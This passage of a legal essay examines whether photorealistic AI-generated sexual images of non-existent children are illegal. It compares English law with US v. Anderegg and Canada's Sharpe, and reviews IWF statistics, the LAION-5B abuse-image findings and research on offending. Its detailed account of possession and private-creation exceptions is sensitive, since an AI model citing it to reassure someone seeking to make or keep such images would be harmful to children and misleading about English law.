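If ministers extend the Act to chatbots, companies will need to know which images are illegal. For a realistic image of a child who does not exist, that will still depend mainly on the definition Parliament wrote in 1994. A company can avoid the uncertainty by blocking every sexualised image of a child, real or imaginary, and has no good reason not to. Ofcom may find the uncertainty harder to avoid, because if it fined a company over wholly synthetic images, the company could argue that they were not illegal content. An appeal might then settle the meaning of the 1978 Act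 before any criminal case does.

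## Two other answers: Anderegg in the United States and Sharpe in Canada

In Anderegg, an American appeal court held on 25 August 2026 that the government could not prosecute a man for keeping obscene AI-generated images of imaginary children in his own home. In Sharpe, decided in 2001, the Supreme Court of Canada upheld a ban that covers imaginary children but made an exception for works that a person creates alone and keeps private. Neither decision binds an English court, but a defendant arguing that the absence of a real child matters would probably start with them.

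### The case against Steven Anderegg

Judge John Lee sets out the allegations in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), his opinion for the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit. In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent what appeared to be AI-generated abuse images to a minor's account. Investigators linked the user's account to Anderegg, a software engineer, and searched his home. According to a court filing reported by The Independent, his devices contained more than 13,000 AI-generated images, many of them child sexual abuse material.

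Prosecutors brought four charges under a federal statute on obscene images of minors:

1. producing the images
2. distributing them
3. transferring them to a child under 16
4. possessing them.

The Star's *US software engineer uses AI and creates trove of 'realistic images'* (2024) quotes the Deputy Attorney General, Lisa Monaco, saying "CSAM generated by AI is still CSAM". The trial judge, James Peterson, thought the US Constitution required a distinction. He dismissed the possession charge but left the other three in place, although Anderegg had also claimed a right to produce obscene material at home. The government appealed against the dismissal. The appeal judges had to assume that the allegations were true, so their decision is not a finding that Anderegg did what he was accused of.

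The government conceded that the charged images did not show an actual child and could not be linked to one. The case is therefore a clearer test of the law on wholly synthetic images than the English prosecutions of Thomas Rowley and Hugh Nelson.

### How the American precedents fit together

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects freedom of speech but not obscenity. Material is obscene if an average person would find that, as a whole, it appeals to a prurient interest, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it has no serious value. This test is closer to the 2009 Act's test for prohibited images than to the 1978 Act's test of indecency.

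The full opinion, in LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), reviews the Supreme Court's earlier decisions, including *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969). In that case, police had found three reels of obscene film in a man's home. The Supreme Court held that the state could not punish him merely for having them there, because it had "no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house" what to read or watch. The Court did not accept Georgia's argument that it was protecting his mind from the effects of obscenity as a reason to enter his home.

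The Court treated photographs of real children differently. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982) it allowed states to ban their sale even if they were not obscene. It reasoned that a photograph is a permanent record of the abuse, that its circulation harms the child again, and that sales give people a financial reason to abuse more children. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990) it let states ban private possession too. Osborne had four photographs at home and relied on *Stanley*, but the Court replied that Ohio was trying to protect the victims and destroy the market, not to control what he thought.

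In 1996 Congress went further and banned any image that "appears to be" of a minor engaged in sexually explicit conduct. The British Parliament had defined a pseudo-photograph by its appearance two years earlier. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down the American ban. It covered images that were neither obscene nor made by abusing a child, so the reasoning in *Ferber* and *Osborne* did not apply. The Court did not rule on a separate provision on altered photographs of real children, which the challengers had not contested, but it remarked that such images "implicate the interests of real children".

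Congress responded in 2003 by passing the statute that prosecutors used against Anderegg. It covers only obscene images, and it applies even if the minor depicted does not exist. The table shows how US law now treats sexually explicit images of children.

| Image | Possessing it at home | Distributing it |
|---|---|---|
| Shows a real child | Congress and the states can ban it (*Osborne*) | Congress and the states can ban it (*Ferber*) |
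| Shows no real child and is obscene | Protected (*Stanley*, as *Anderegg* applies it) | Congress and the states can ban it |
| Shows no real child and is not obscene | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) | Protected (*Free Speech Coalition*) |

The last row shows where English law differs most from American law. In England, making or distributing a wholly synthetic image that is indecent but not obscene can lead to a ten-year sentence, while in the United States the government cannot ban such an image.

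### The government's arguments

The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because the charge involved interstate commerce as well as private possession. Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines, and he had downloaded the image generator from the internet. The judges answered that Stanley's films had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The requirement for a link to commerce exists to give Congress the power to legislate, and the government still wanted to punish Anderegg for what he kept at home.

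It also relied on a sentence from a later Supreme Court case to argue that *Stanley* protected only obscene material involving adults. The judges rejected this too, because *Stanley* had depended on where the material was, not on what it showed.

That left the possibility, mentioned in a footnote in *Stanley*, that a compelling reason might override the right to possess some kinds of material. The government offered four reasons, but the Seventh Circuit found that the Supreme Court had rejected all of them in 2002.

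| The government's reason | The Supreme Court's answer in *Free Speech Coalition* |
|---|---|
| Offenders can use the images to groom children | The government cannot ban speech that is fit for adults because children might see it |
| The images normalise abuse and may encourage it | A tendency to encourage crime is not enough without a much more direct link |
| Banning them would shrink the market for images of real abuse | If synthetic images were a perfect substitute, they would drive out the real ones, since few people would risk prosecution by abusing a child |
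| Investigators increasingly cannot tell real images from synthetic ones | The government cannot suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech |

The Supreme Court had left some room for better evidence on the second point. But the Seventh Circuit compared the government's brief with the one from 2001 and found that the new one "merely restates the same arguments". The judges admitted to "some misgivings" about the result, but said that a lower court has to follow the Supreme Court however much technology has changed, because only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions.

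The fourth reason is open to criticism. The images in *Free Speech Coalition* were lawful speech because they were not obscene. Anderegg's alleged images were obscene, so the Constitution did not protect them outside his home, and the government could argue that it was suppressing very little lawful speech. The government pointed out that the new statute was limited to obscenity, but the judges thought this made no difference when the government's reasons for the ban were the same. The Supreme Court could disagree without overruling either of its earlier decisions.

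Anderegg's victory may also not help people who generate images themselves very much. He still faces the production charge, and the Seventh Circuit did not consider whether the Constitution protects production at home. If the Constitution does not, a person could have a right to keep an obscene synthetic image and still commit a crime by creating it. English law likewise treats making an image more severely than keeping it.

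### What the judges asked of the Supreme Court

Lee also wrote a separate opinion, which one of the other two judges joined, asking the Supreme Court for guidance "if an appropriate case should arise". He recalled that two justices had foreseen the problem in 2002. Justice Thomas had written that if technology made it impossible to prove that children in pornographic images were real, the government might have a compelling reason to restrict some lawful images as well. Lee thought technology might have reached that point. He cited evidence that synthetic images take up investigators' time, and that offenders can disguise photographs of real abuse by making them look computer-generated.

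He added an argument that the government had not made. Researchers have found hundreds of abuse images in a major collection used to train image generators. If demand for synthetic images creates demand for photographs of real abuse to use in training, there are real victims, and the reasoning in *Osborne* might apply. The campaign group PACT makes the related point in *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM* that AI-generated material "is not created in a vacuum".

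This is a good argument against a model trained on abuse images, but it is harder to apply to a particular picture the model generates. The abuse images may have been in the training data by accident, and using the finished model does not necessarily cause anyone to look for more. Lee accepted that the evidence in Anderegg's case was not enough to decide the point.

The government does not appear to have asked for a rehearing or for Supreme Court review, although only the courts' dockets can confirm this. The usual 90-day period for requesting Supreme Court review ended on 23 November 2026, but a justice can extend it by up to 60 days. *7th Circuit affirms First Amendment bars criminal count* (2026), a post on the law blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, describes the case as likely to reach the Supreme Court.

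Two writers at the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, have called on the Court to revisit the law. Lyons (2026), in *Court Decision Shines Light on AI-Generated Child Pornography*, argues that the Court could not have imagined AI-generated CSAM on this scale in 2002 and should at least reconsider its reasons. On 10 November, Calvert (2026), in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must*, was still urging the Court to clarify the law.

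In March 2026 the lawyers Hall and Carpenter (2026) gave the Court another opportunity to consider the 2003 statute when they asked it, in *Eddie Scott Seaton v. United States of America*, to review a conviction over a hand-drawn cartoon that depicted no real person. That case is a less useful test for photorealistic images, because nobody could mistake the cartoon for a record of abuse.

### Sharpe and the private-works exception

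Canada's Criminal Code bans more material than the American statute. McDaniel, McIlhone and colleagues quote the Code's definition of child pornography in *'Group L': 'R. v. Sharpe', 2001 SCC 2*. It includes a visual representation of a person who "is or is depicted as being" under 18 and engaged in explicit sexual activity, and the material does not have to be obscene.

Robin Sharpe, who was charged with possession, argued that the law violated his freedom of expression under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Two lower courts agreed. The CBC's background article *INDEPTH* quotes the British Columbia Court of Appeal's view that the offence was "one step removed from criminalizing simply having objectionable thoughts".

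In *R. v. Sharpe* (2001), all nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the ban, but six of them added two exceptions. The first covers writing or pictures that the accused created alone, keeps alone and intends only for personal use. York University's *The Sharpe decision on possession and distribution of child pornography* quotes the phrase for this category, "self-created expressive material". The second covers private recordings of lawful sexual activity and resembles the English exception for couples in section 1A of the 1978 Act.

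The majority thought that punishing these works would intrude deeply on private thought and self-expression while doing little to protect children. It applied the exceptions to making as well as possession, which the American courts have not done for Anderegg. A person who shows the work to somebody else loses the protection of the first exception.

The same judges also held that "person" in the Canadian definition includes imaginary people, partly because it was already difficult to distinguish a real person from a computer creation. An English prosecutor could cite this against a defendant who argues that "the person shown" in section 7(8) of the 1978 Act must exist. The two statutes are worded differently, but they raise much the same question.

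Sharpe then went back for trial. In March 2002 the trial court acquitted him of possessing written child pornography but convicted him over photographs.

### AI images in Canadian courts

Lexpert's *AI child pornography is here* explains that the Criminal Code does not distinguish between AI-created material and images of real children, so prosecutors and judges treat offenders the same way. Canadian courts have reasoned that AI images create a marketplace that leads to further exploitation of children. The US Supreme Court called a similar argument implausible in 2002. The marketplace argument also has little force against somebody who generates an image and never shares it, which is the situation the first *Sharpe* exception covers.

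Canadian police also bring charges without evidence of a real victim. In *Police charge man in child pornography investigation*, Halifax Regional Police announced charges of publishing, distributing and possessing child pornography, but said the evidence did not yet suggest that real children had been used or harmed. The *Sharpe* exception would not help a defendant who had distributed the material.

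No Canadian court appears to have decided whether the exception covers AI-generated images. A user would have to show that they had created the image "alone", as somebody who draws a picture plainly has. If the image comes from an online generator, a prosecutor could argue that the company helped to create it. The company may also have kept a copy, in which case the user does not hold the image alone. A user who runs the program on their own computer has a better argument, since a writer who uses a word processor is still the only author of the story.

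A court might also ask whether typing a request is the kind of self-expression the judges meant to protect, since they had in mind things like diaries and drawings. A short request to an image generator involves much less of the user's own work than a drawing, and the result may be indistinguishable from a photograph of abuse. But the exception covers any "visual representation", and a rule about private works would be hard to apply if judges had to measure the effort put into each one.

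According to the University of Oxford's *AI Justice Atlas Canada* (2026), the Supreme Court of Canada said in 2025 that it was particularly disturbed by the spread of AI-generated child pornography, and called deepfakes "a present and growing danger for children worldwide". This suggests the Court would not be eager to extend the *Sharpe* exception.

But the Court is still willing to limit the law where it is too broad. Mach (2025), in *Mandatory one-year prison sentences for possessing, accessing child porn unconstitutional*, reports that the Court struck down the minimum sentences for possessing and accessing child pornography by five votes to four. The majority thought a year in prison would be grossly disproportionate in some situations the offences cover. A judge can therefore pass a lower sentence if the facts justify it, and a defendant could argue that an image showing no real child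 does so.

### Why an English court cannot do the same

Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, says the American judges worked within a constitutional structure with no real counterpart in the United Kingdom. The most important difference is that British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. In England, no judge could have dismissed Anderegg's possession charge on the ground that Parliament had no power to create the offence.

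A defendant can rely on the Human Rights Act 1998, which allows British courts to apply the rights in the European Convention on Human Rights. Under section 3, a court must interpret legislation compatibly with those rights if possible. If it is not possible, section 4 allows the higher courts to declare the legislation incompatible. This puts pressure on Parliament to change the law, but the legislation remains in force, so the defendant's conviction would stand.

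Section 3 would therefore be much more useful to a defendant, who could use it to revive the argument that "the person shown" means a real person, even if that is not the natural reading. But limiting the phrase to real people would go further than a privacy argument requires, because it would also take the distribution of wholly synthetic images outside the 1978 Act.

A court could instead read an exception for private works into section 1, much as the Canadian judges did. But Parliament has already written detailed exceptions for couples and for investigating crime, and has decided that a person charged with making an image cannot rely on a legitimate reason. In *Ghaidan v Godin-Mendoza* (2004), the House of Lords held that section 3 of the Human Rights Act 1998 does not let judges adopt a meaning that goes against a fundamental feature of an Act. A general exception for private use might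 well go against such a feature.

The Convention rights also allow more restrictions than the American ones do. Article 8 protects private life and Article 10 protects freedom of expression, but both allow limits that are clearly set out in law and necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as preventing crime and protecting morals or the rights of others. In *Stanley* the US Supreme Court rejected protecting a man's mind from obscenity as a reason to punish him for what he kept at home. But the European Court of Human Rights held in *Handyside v United Kingdom* (1976) that the British authorities could seize a book for schoolchildren to protect children's morals, and that national authorities have some freedom to decide what such protection requires.

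### Could a human-rights challenge succeed?

Suppose a man uses his own laptop to generate one photorealistic, indecent image of a child who does not exist. He shows it to nobody and has records that prove how he made it. The prosecution charges him with making an indecent pseudo-photograph, on facts about as favourable to the defence as possible.

The UK Supreme Court set out the modern test of proportionality in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). A court asks whether the aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim, whether a less intrusive measure would have worked, and whether the measure strikes a fair balance.

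The man would almost certainly lose on the first question, since protecting children is a very important aim. He would probably lose on the second too, because a rational connection is not a demanding requirement. He could distinguish *Smethurst*, which upheld the offence of making, because he has exploited nobody. But the prosecution could rely on the difficulty of telling real and synthetic images apart, or on the risk of grooming, without proving that his image would harm a child.

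His best argument is that Parliament had less intrusive options. It could have adopted an exception like the one in *Sharpe*, which Canada has had for more than 25 years. It could also have allowed a defence, similar to the one Ost proposed for cartoons, for people who prove that an image is wholly synthetic. Parliament's more lenient treatment of cartoons of imaginary children also helps him.

The prosecution would answer that these options would bring back the problem of proof that Parliament removed in 1994. An offender might forge records to pass off a photograph of real abuse as synthetic, and investigators would have to examine every claim that an image was synthetic before they knew whether there was a child to protect. The owner of a private image can also send it to thousands of people in seconds. Anderegg's prosecutors allege that he shared his images.

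This answer is strong in most cases but weaker against a man whose records are genuine and whom the police have already investigated. He could say he is being punished to make it easier to convict other people. The prosecution would have to reply that having a clear rule for everyone justifies some harsh results. Courts do accept such rules. In a 2022 case about protests near abortion clinics, the UK Supreme Court held that an offence can be proportionate in itself, so the trial court does not have to weigh the defendant's rights separately in every case.

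Fair balance is a closer question. In *Dudgeon v United Kingdom* (1981), the European Court held that a state needs particularly serious reasons to interfere with the most intimate parts of private life. It ruled that Northern Ireland could not punish men for private, consensual sex with each other, even though many people there thought it immoral. The man with the laptop could argue that disgust at his image is also not enough to justify punishing him, and that a maximum of ten years in prison is a severe penalty for something nobody else has seen.

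The prosecution could say that *Dudgeon* concerned a relationship between adults and a central part of a person's identity, while the image has little value as expression and belongs to a category that may endanger children. It could also point to the Council of Europe's 2007 convention on the sexual exploitation of children, which requires countries to criminalise child pornography but lets them opt out of punishing the production and possession of material consisting only of realistic images of children who do not exist. European states have therefore considered this question and agreed that each may decide it for itself.

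The opt-out also helps the defendant, because it shows that a country can protect children without punishing him. But the European Court usually gives national authorities more freedom where European states disagree, and a British court would probably respect Parliament's choice. The challenge would most likely fail if the image showed serious abuse.

He would have a better chance with a mildly indecent image. Its content would be less extreme than anything the 2009 Act covers, and the prosecution would have to explain why the image is criminal when he could lawfully keep a cartoon of the same scene. A court could still find the offence compatible with his rights because ten years is only the maximum sentence and a judge can impose much less.

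## Whether images of no real child harm children: the evidence

If the man with the laptop challenged his conviction, the prosecution would have to explain what harm an image like his might do. The familiar explanation for a photograph of a real child is that it records what somebody did to that child, that each copy prolongs the wrong, and that collectors encourage others to take more.

None of this applies directly to a child who does not exist, so ministers, police and charities give other reasons for banning wholly synthetic images. They argue that AI models learn from photographs of real abuse, that synthetic images take up police time, that viewers may go on to abuse children, and that offenders use the images for grooming and blackmail. American judges found similar reasons insufficient under the First Amendment, but an English court could give them more weight if the evidence supports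 them.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation counts

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) identified 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025 (Pandey, 2026, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*). The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* puts the 2025 total at 4,586, or 1% of all the abuse images the IWF recorded that year.

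These totals leave out videos. The table adds them, using the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* for 2024 and *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* for 2025.

| Year | Realistic still images | Realistic videos | Prohibited images and videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 7,050 | 13 | 581 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 | 82 |

The number of still images fell by about a third in 2025, so part of the rise in 2026 is a recovery from a low year. The IWF's analysts think some people may have switched to making videos when new programs became available. The IWF also says its totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports.

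Prohibited images fell from almost 8% of the AI-generated total to 1%, so the 1978 Act, which covers realistic images, matters even more than the IWF's 2024 forum study suggested.

The figures include only the images analysts found. Desmarais (2026) reports in *‘Infinite violations’* that the IWF calls its data "a partial view", because analysts cannot go behind paywalls or into encrypted spaces. Images that a man generates on his own computer and never shares will not appear in the figures.

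The IWF does not publish the number of images that show recognisable children. Its *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* says AI videos "often" include real, recognisable victims, which could mean a fifth of the videos or most of them.

The way analysts identify AI-generated images also makes the proportion hard to estimate. According to Desmarais, they label an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim says it is, or if its creator has explained how they used AI. The IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) adds that analysts often recognise an image as synthetic only because they know the victim. They don't have that clue when a convincing image shows no real child, so they may record it as a photograph. The count therefore probably includes too few wholly synthetic images and too large a share of images of known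 victims.

In 2025 the IWF placed 64% of the still images in Category C, the least serious, compared with 50% of other abuse images. But 23% were in Category A, the most serious, compared with 15% of the others. The Category C share matters because the indecency test covers mild images that might be lawful to possess if they were cartoons. For those images, the prosecution cannot rely on extreme content to justify the offence.

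### The misleading American figures

American figures are much larger, but many do not measure AI-generated images. In the first half of 2025, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting hotline, received 485,000 reports marked "Generative AI". Many people took this to mean a huge number of synthetic images.

Amazon had sent 380,000 of those reports, and none concerned AI-generated material. The company was scanning pictures it had collected to train its models and reporting apparent matches with known abuse photographs. Pfefferkorn calculates in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78% of all the reports therefore involved no AI-generated abuse images. The rest may not have involved any either, because companies tick the same box when a user types a request for such an image or uploads an existing photograph.

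The confusion may be continuing. In November 2026, IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* reported a Childlight finding that AI-linked reports to the hotline had risen from 4,700 to more than 400,000. Unless Childlight excluded reports like Amazon's, that comparison is weak evidence of how many synthetic images people are making.

### Abuse photographs in the LAION-5B dataset

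One reason to treat a synthetic image as harmful is that the model that made it may have learned from photographs of real abuse. The best-known evidence is a Stanford University study, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). It examined LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion links to online pictures, with captions, which developers had used to train popular image generators.

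Thiel told Tech Policy Press that the work began after somebody outside Stanford noticed suspicious material in the dataset and could not get anyone to act. Nobody could check billions of pictures by eye, and looking for abuse photographs would have raised legal problems, so the researchers compared digital fingerprints of the pictures with those of known abuse images. Some fingerprints match only an identical file, while others can match a resized or slightly altered picture. The researchers also used software to look for pictures similar to the known ones, and outside organisations verified new candidates.

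The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* found 3,226 suspected abuse images in a dataset from LAION, a German non-profit, and outside organisations validated 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media. According to the paper, the researchers did not view any abuse images, and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection confirmed matches where possible. LAION withdrew the dataset.

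LAION (2024) then checked the dataset against about 16 million fingerprints from child-protection charities and others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, or roughly one in 2.6 million. LAION called this an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. But fingerprints can match only images that somebody has already identified, so the figure excludes any abuse photographs that nobody had yet reported.

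### Later findings and what developers changed

NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images, also contained images of abuse. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* describes a search that found nearly 680 images known or suspected to be abusive, or about one in every thousand. More than 120 of them showed identified or known victims. The rate was far higher than in LAION-5B, which is not surprising because NudeNet consisted largely of sexual images.

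Researchers used NudeNet to train programs that detect nudity rather than generate pictures. If training a program on a victim's photograph wrongs the victim, then training some of the tools for keeping such pictures off the internet also wronged victims.

Developers have become more careful since 2023. LAION released a cleaned version of its dataset and warned that automatic filters alone were not reliable enough. It advised other developers to check their collections against the charities' lists of fingerprints. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all say they search their training data for abuse material, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). A data scientist at Thorn, which makes detection tools, said many more companies were asking for help.

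Amazon says it removed the material it found before training its models. It also says many of its reports were false alarms because it set its scanner to report doubtful matches. NCMEC complained that the reports were useless to the police because Amazon did not say where the pictures came from.

Cleaning new datasets does not change models that people have already downloaded. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel urged websites to stop offering older models without safeguards, which people often used to make abuse images. Withdrawing a model from a website does not delete the copies on people's computers.

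### Does the training make each image harmful?

The victims have a stronger complaint against the developer than against a person who later generates a picture. Thiel found abuse photographs in the dataset but did not test how they affected the pictures a model produced. Researchers would have to compare otherwise identical models trained with and without the photographs. If the photographs made no difference, the user's picture would have little connection with the victims.

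The training argument also depends on the model used. It would not apply to images from a model trained without abuse photographs, but the 1978 Act would still treat an indecent, realistic image from that model as a pseudo-photograph. The argument therefore justifies the new offence covering CSA image-generators better than it justifies the offence of making an image.

The evidence of harm is strongest where offenders adapt a model using abuse photographs. These offenders need source pictures, so they may create demand for new ones. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports that its analysts have seen offenders discuss secretly filming real children for this purpose. That is a serious and direct harm, but those offenders wanted to turn footage of particular children into abuse videos, so the videos would not be wholly synthetic.

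### Police time and the search for real children

When police find an abuse image they have not seen before, they need to know whether the child is still in danger. If the image is synthetic, they may search for a child who does not exist. Dismissing a real photograph as synthetic is worse, because then nobody looks for the child.

AI-generated images are becoming harder to tell from real photographs. IWF analysts used to notice that they looked too polished, but by 2025 many were grainy and badly lit, like ordinary snapshots. The IWF said in its 2024 figures that even trained analysts might be unable to distinguish the most convincing ones.

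Detection software is not yet reliable. Police tested tools on finished cases, where they could check the answers, and got mixed results. According to the College of Policing article, investigators still look for visual clues, such as shadows that fall in the wrong direction.

Even a fairly accurate tool for detecting AI-generated images could be dangerous when such images are rare. Suppose the police have 10,000 abuse images, of which 1% are AI-generated, the same proportion as in the IWF's figures for 2025. A tool that is right 95% of the time about both kinds of image would correctly label 95 of the 100 synthetic images, but it would also wrongly label 495 of the 9,900 photographs as synthetic. More than four-fifths of the images it labelled synthetic would show real children. An officer could use the tool to decide which images to examine first, but could not safely rely on it to decide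 when to stop looking for a child.

The risk to investigations is real, but nobody seems to have measured how many hours the police spend on children who turn out not to exist. The College of Policing article says that forensic services are already stretched and that investigators "could become overwhelmed", but it also describes AI cases as the exception. In 2024, NCJA reported a prediction by the Stanford researcher Shelby Grossman that realistic AI content would almost certainly flood the American hotline in the coming years. Pfefferkorn, who worked with her on a later study, concluded in January 2026 that reports of AI-generated images were still "very low-volume".

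A critic could accept all of this and still question how a ban helps the police. An officer who finds a realistic image has to consider whether the child is real, whatever the law says about synthetic images. The ban saves time only if it leads people to make or share fewer of them. It could even add to police work, because officers then have to investigate people who have no other illegal material.

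The ban does help prosecutors in court. The IWF warns of a "deepfake defence", in which an offender claims that genuine evidence of abuse is AI-generated. This defence should fail on a charge of making or possessing an indecent image, because the 1978 Act covers both real photographs and realistic fakes, as Akdeniz pointed out in 1997.

The Act cannot defeat the same defence to a charge of abusing the child. If the prosecution relies on a video to prove a rape, it still has to satisfy the jury that the rape happened. A conviction for the image would carry a much lower maximum sentence than one for rape and would not establish what the defendant did to the child.

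### Do the images lead to abuse, or replace it?

Officials often state that AI-generated images make offending worse. Helen Rance, a deputy director of the National Crime Agency, says in the IWF's March 2026 release that such material "fuels and escalates offending". The College of Policing article calls it "proven" that the material is more likely to increase addiction. The IWF says the material increases the risk of contact offending (the physical abuse of a child). None cites a study alongside the claim.

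Childlight describes a "hotly contested debate" in which some argue that AI-generated images could divert potential offenders from abusing real children, while others fear that the images are the first step towards such abuse. A third possibility is that the images make little difference, because the same sexual interest leads some people both to look for images and to abuse children.

Research is mostly about people caught with photographs of real children. *Contact Sexual Offending by Men With Online Sexual Offenses* (Seto, Hanson and Babchishin, 2011) combined the results of earlier studies. About 12% of 4,464 online offenders had an official record of an earlier contact offence. In six self-report studies covering 523 men, about 55% admitted one.

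The gap between 12% and 55% shows how much abuse may be missing from official records, but neither figure shows that the images caused the abuse. A man may have abused a child before he looked for images. This kind of information also often comes from men in treatment programmes, who may differ from other offenders.

The same authors also examined reoffending among 2,630 online offenders, whom researchers followed for between one and a half and six years. About 2% committed a new contact offence that came to light, and 3.4% committed a new image offence. A smaller Swiss study by Endrass and colleagues (2009), *The Consumption of Internet Child Pornography and Violent and Sex Offending*, followed 231 men for six years after a police operation. About 1% had a record of a contact offence before the operation, and about 1% committed one afterwards.

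These low figures count against the idea that most viewers soon go on to abuse a child, but they do not show that viewing is safe. Much abuse never reaches the police, and men who have been caught may behave differently from men who have not. Without a comparable group who did not view the images, researchers also cannot tell whether viewing raised the rate.

The main evidence that such images divert people from abusing children comes from national crime figures. *Pornography and Sex Crimes in the Czech Republic* (Diamond, Jozifkova and Weiss, 2011) covers the period after communist rule ended, when pornography became legal and possessing child pornography was not a crime. Reported child sexual abuse fell. But so much else changed that the fall may have had other causes, and the figures do not show what any offender had viewed. The material in circulation also included photographs of real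 children, so the study is no argument for legalising that material.

None of this research tested AI-generated images, which did not exist in their present form at the time. No study appears to have followed people who viewed only wholly synthetic images. Childlight says research on the effects of non-realistic images, such as cartoons, is "not yet robust".

The older results may not apply to AI-generated images, which could be more harmful or less. Somebody who avoided photographs because a child had suffered might feel free to look at synthetic images. An image generator can also supply whatever its user asks for, without the limits of an existing collection. But somebody who would otherwise look for photographs of real abuse might use synthetic images instead.

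Better evidence will be difficult to get. Researchers cannot ethically give volunteers abuse images to see who offends. They could follow offenders whose collections were entirely synthetic, but they would first have to find enough of them and establish that the images were synthetic. They could also compare countries with different laws, since the IWF says that AI-generated abuse imagery is not illegal in every EU member state, but those countries will differ in other ways too.

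A study that found no overall effect would not settle the question, because the images might lead some people towards abuse and divert others from it. Parliament does not have to wait for certainty when the possible harm is so serious. But that argument is strongest when the precaution itself is safe, and a ban would put children at greater risk if diversion were the stronger effect. The behavioural evidence does not justify confidence on either side.

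### Grooming and blackmail

Grooming and blackmail are easier to connect with harm than private viewing is, because there is a real child at the other end.

There is clear evidence that children are worried about faked images of themselves. Report Remove, run by the IWF and the helpline Childline, helps under-18s get sexual images of themselves taken down. It received 420 reports about suspected fakes in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. By the end of June, the service had acted on 268 reports that involved both confirmed abuse material and suspected faking, according to ESCB. These figures may include images altered without AI.

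Other pupils may have made some of these fakes. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, based on 52 interviews and documents from American school districts, found it unclear how often pupils make fake nude pictures of each other.

All these pictures show real children, and a threat to publish one works because friends and family would recognise the child. The risk of blackmail is therefore a strong reason to ban copied likenesses and altered photographs, but it hardly applies to wholly synthetic images, which show no real child.

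Even for images of real children, the scale of AI blackmail is uncertain. The IWF wrote in its 2025 figures that it was "worried about the threat", but gave no number of cases. The IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* says that blackmail reports in 2026 have already passed the total for 2025 and that 95% involve boys. By contrast, 97% of the AI-generated images the IWF assessed in 2025 showed girls. The two figures measure different things, but they suggest most of the AI images analysts find are not made for this kind of blackmail.

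Grooming does not depend on the child in the image being recognisable. An offender might show a child a synthetic image to make abuse seem normal, or use one to pose as another child. Synthetic images could be as effective as photographs for this, and easier to obtain. None of the IWF's figures measures how often this happens.

A critic could answer that the law should punish the grooming itself. Section 12 of the Sexual Offences Act 2003 already makes it an offence to cause a child under 16 to look at an image of sexual activity for sexual gratification, and the Act expressly includes images of imaginary people. The offender in this example would commit a crime even if possessing the image were legal.

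The prosecution's best reply is that section 12 applies only after the offender has reached a child, whereas an offence of making or possessing the image lets the police act earlier. Banning any object that people can use to commit crimes would also let the police act earlier, but the law does not ban them all. It usually either requires proof of intent or limits the ban to things with little legitimate use. Synthetic abuse images fit the second category fairly well, so banning them is easier to justify than banning kitchen knives, but this does not show that most people who make them intend to groom anyone.

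### Harm or morality?

In the title of her 2010 article on fabricated images, Suzanne Ost asks whether criminalising them is "A Matter of Harm or Morality?" She was writing mainly about the offence that covers cartoons, but the question is just as difficult for photorealistic images. The defence she proposed for completely fabricated images would depend largely on harm to real children.

Some explanations that mention harm are really about disgust. A minister who says that an image "normalises" abuse may mean that it makes viewers more likely to abuse children, which is a claim about harm and needs evidence. But the minister may instead mean that nobody should enjoy looking at such a picture, which is a moral judgment that no study of offenders could disprove.

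The classic liberal position, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), is that the state may use force against people only to prevent harm to others. On this view, someone who makes synthetic abuse images may be doing something disgusting, but other people's disgust does not count as harm to them. If it did, a majority could ban any private conduct that upset it. Lord Devlin, a judge, argued in *The Enforcement of Morals* (1965) that a society may use the criminal law to protect the shared morality that holds it together. A supporter of that view would have little trouble justifying a ban on these images, since almost everyone condemns them.

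The liberal position does not require proof that each image harms somebody. The law punishes drunk drivers who get home safely, because drunk driving is dangerous in general. But there is good evidence that drunk drivers cause more crashes, and there is no comparable evidence that wholly synthetic images lead to more abuse. A liberal could more easily accept the ban as a way to stop people passing off photographs of real abuse as synthetic, since that argument does not depend on whether viewers go on to abuse children.

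### Do the images degrade children as a group?

Some critics argue that synthetic images wrong children as a group, because even an image of an invented child conveys that it is acceptable for adults to treat real children as sexual objects. They compare this to the way a racist cartoon can insult people whom the artist never met. The argument doesn't require harm to a particular child, but it is meant to rest on more than disgust.

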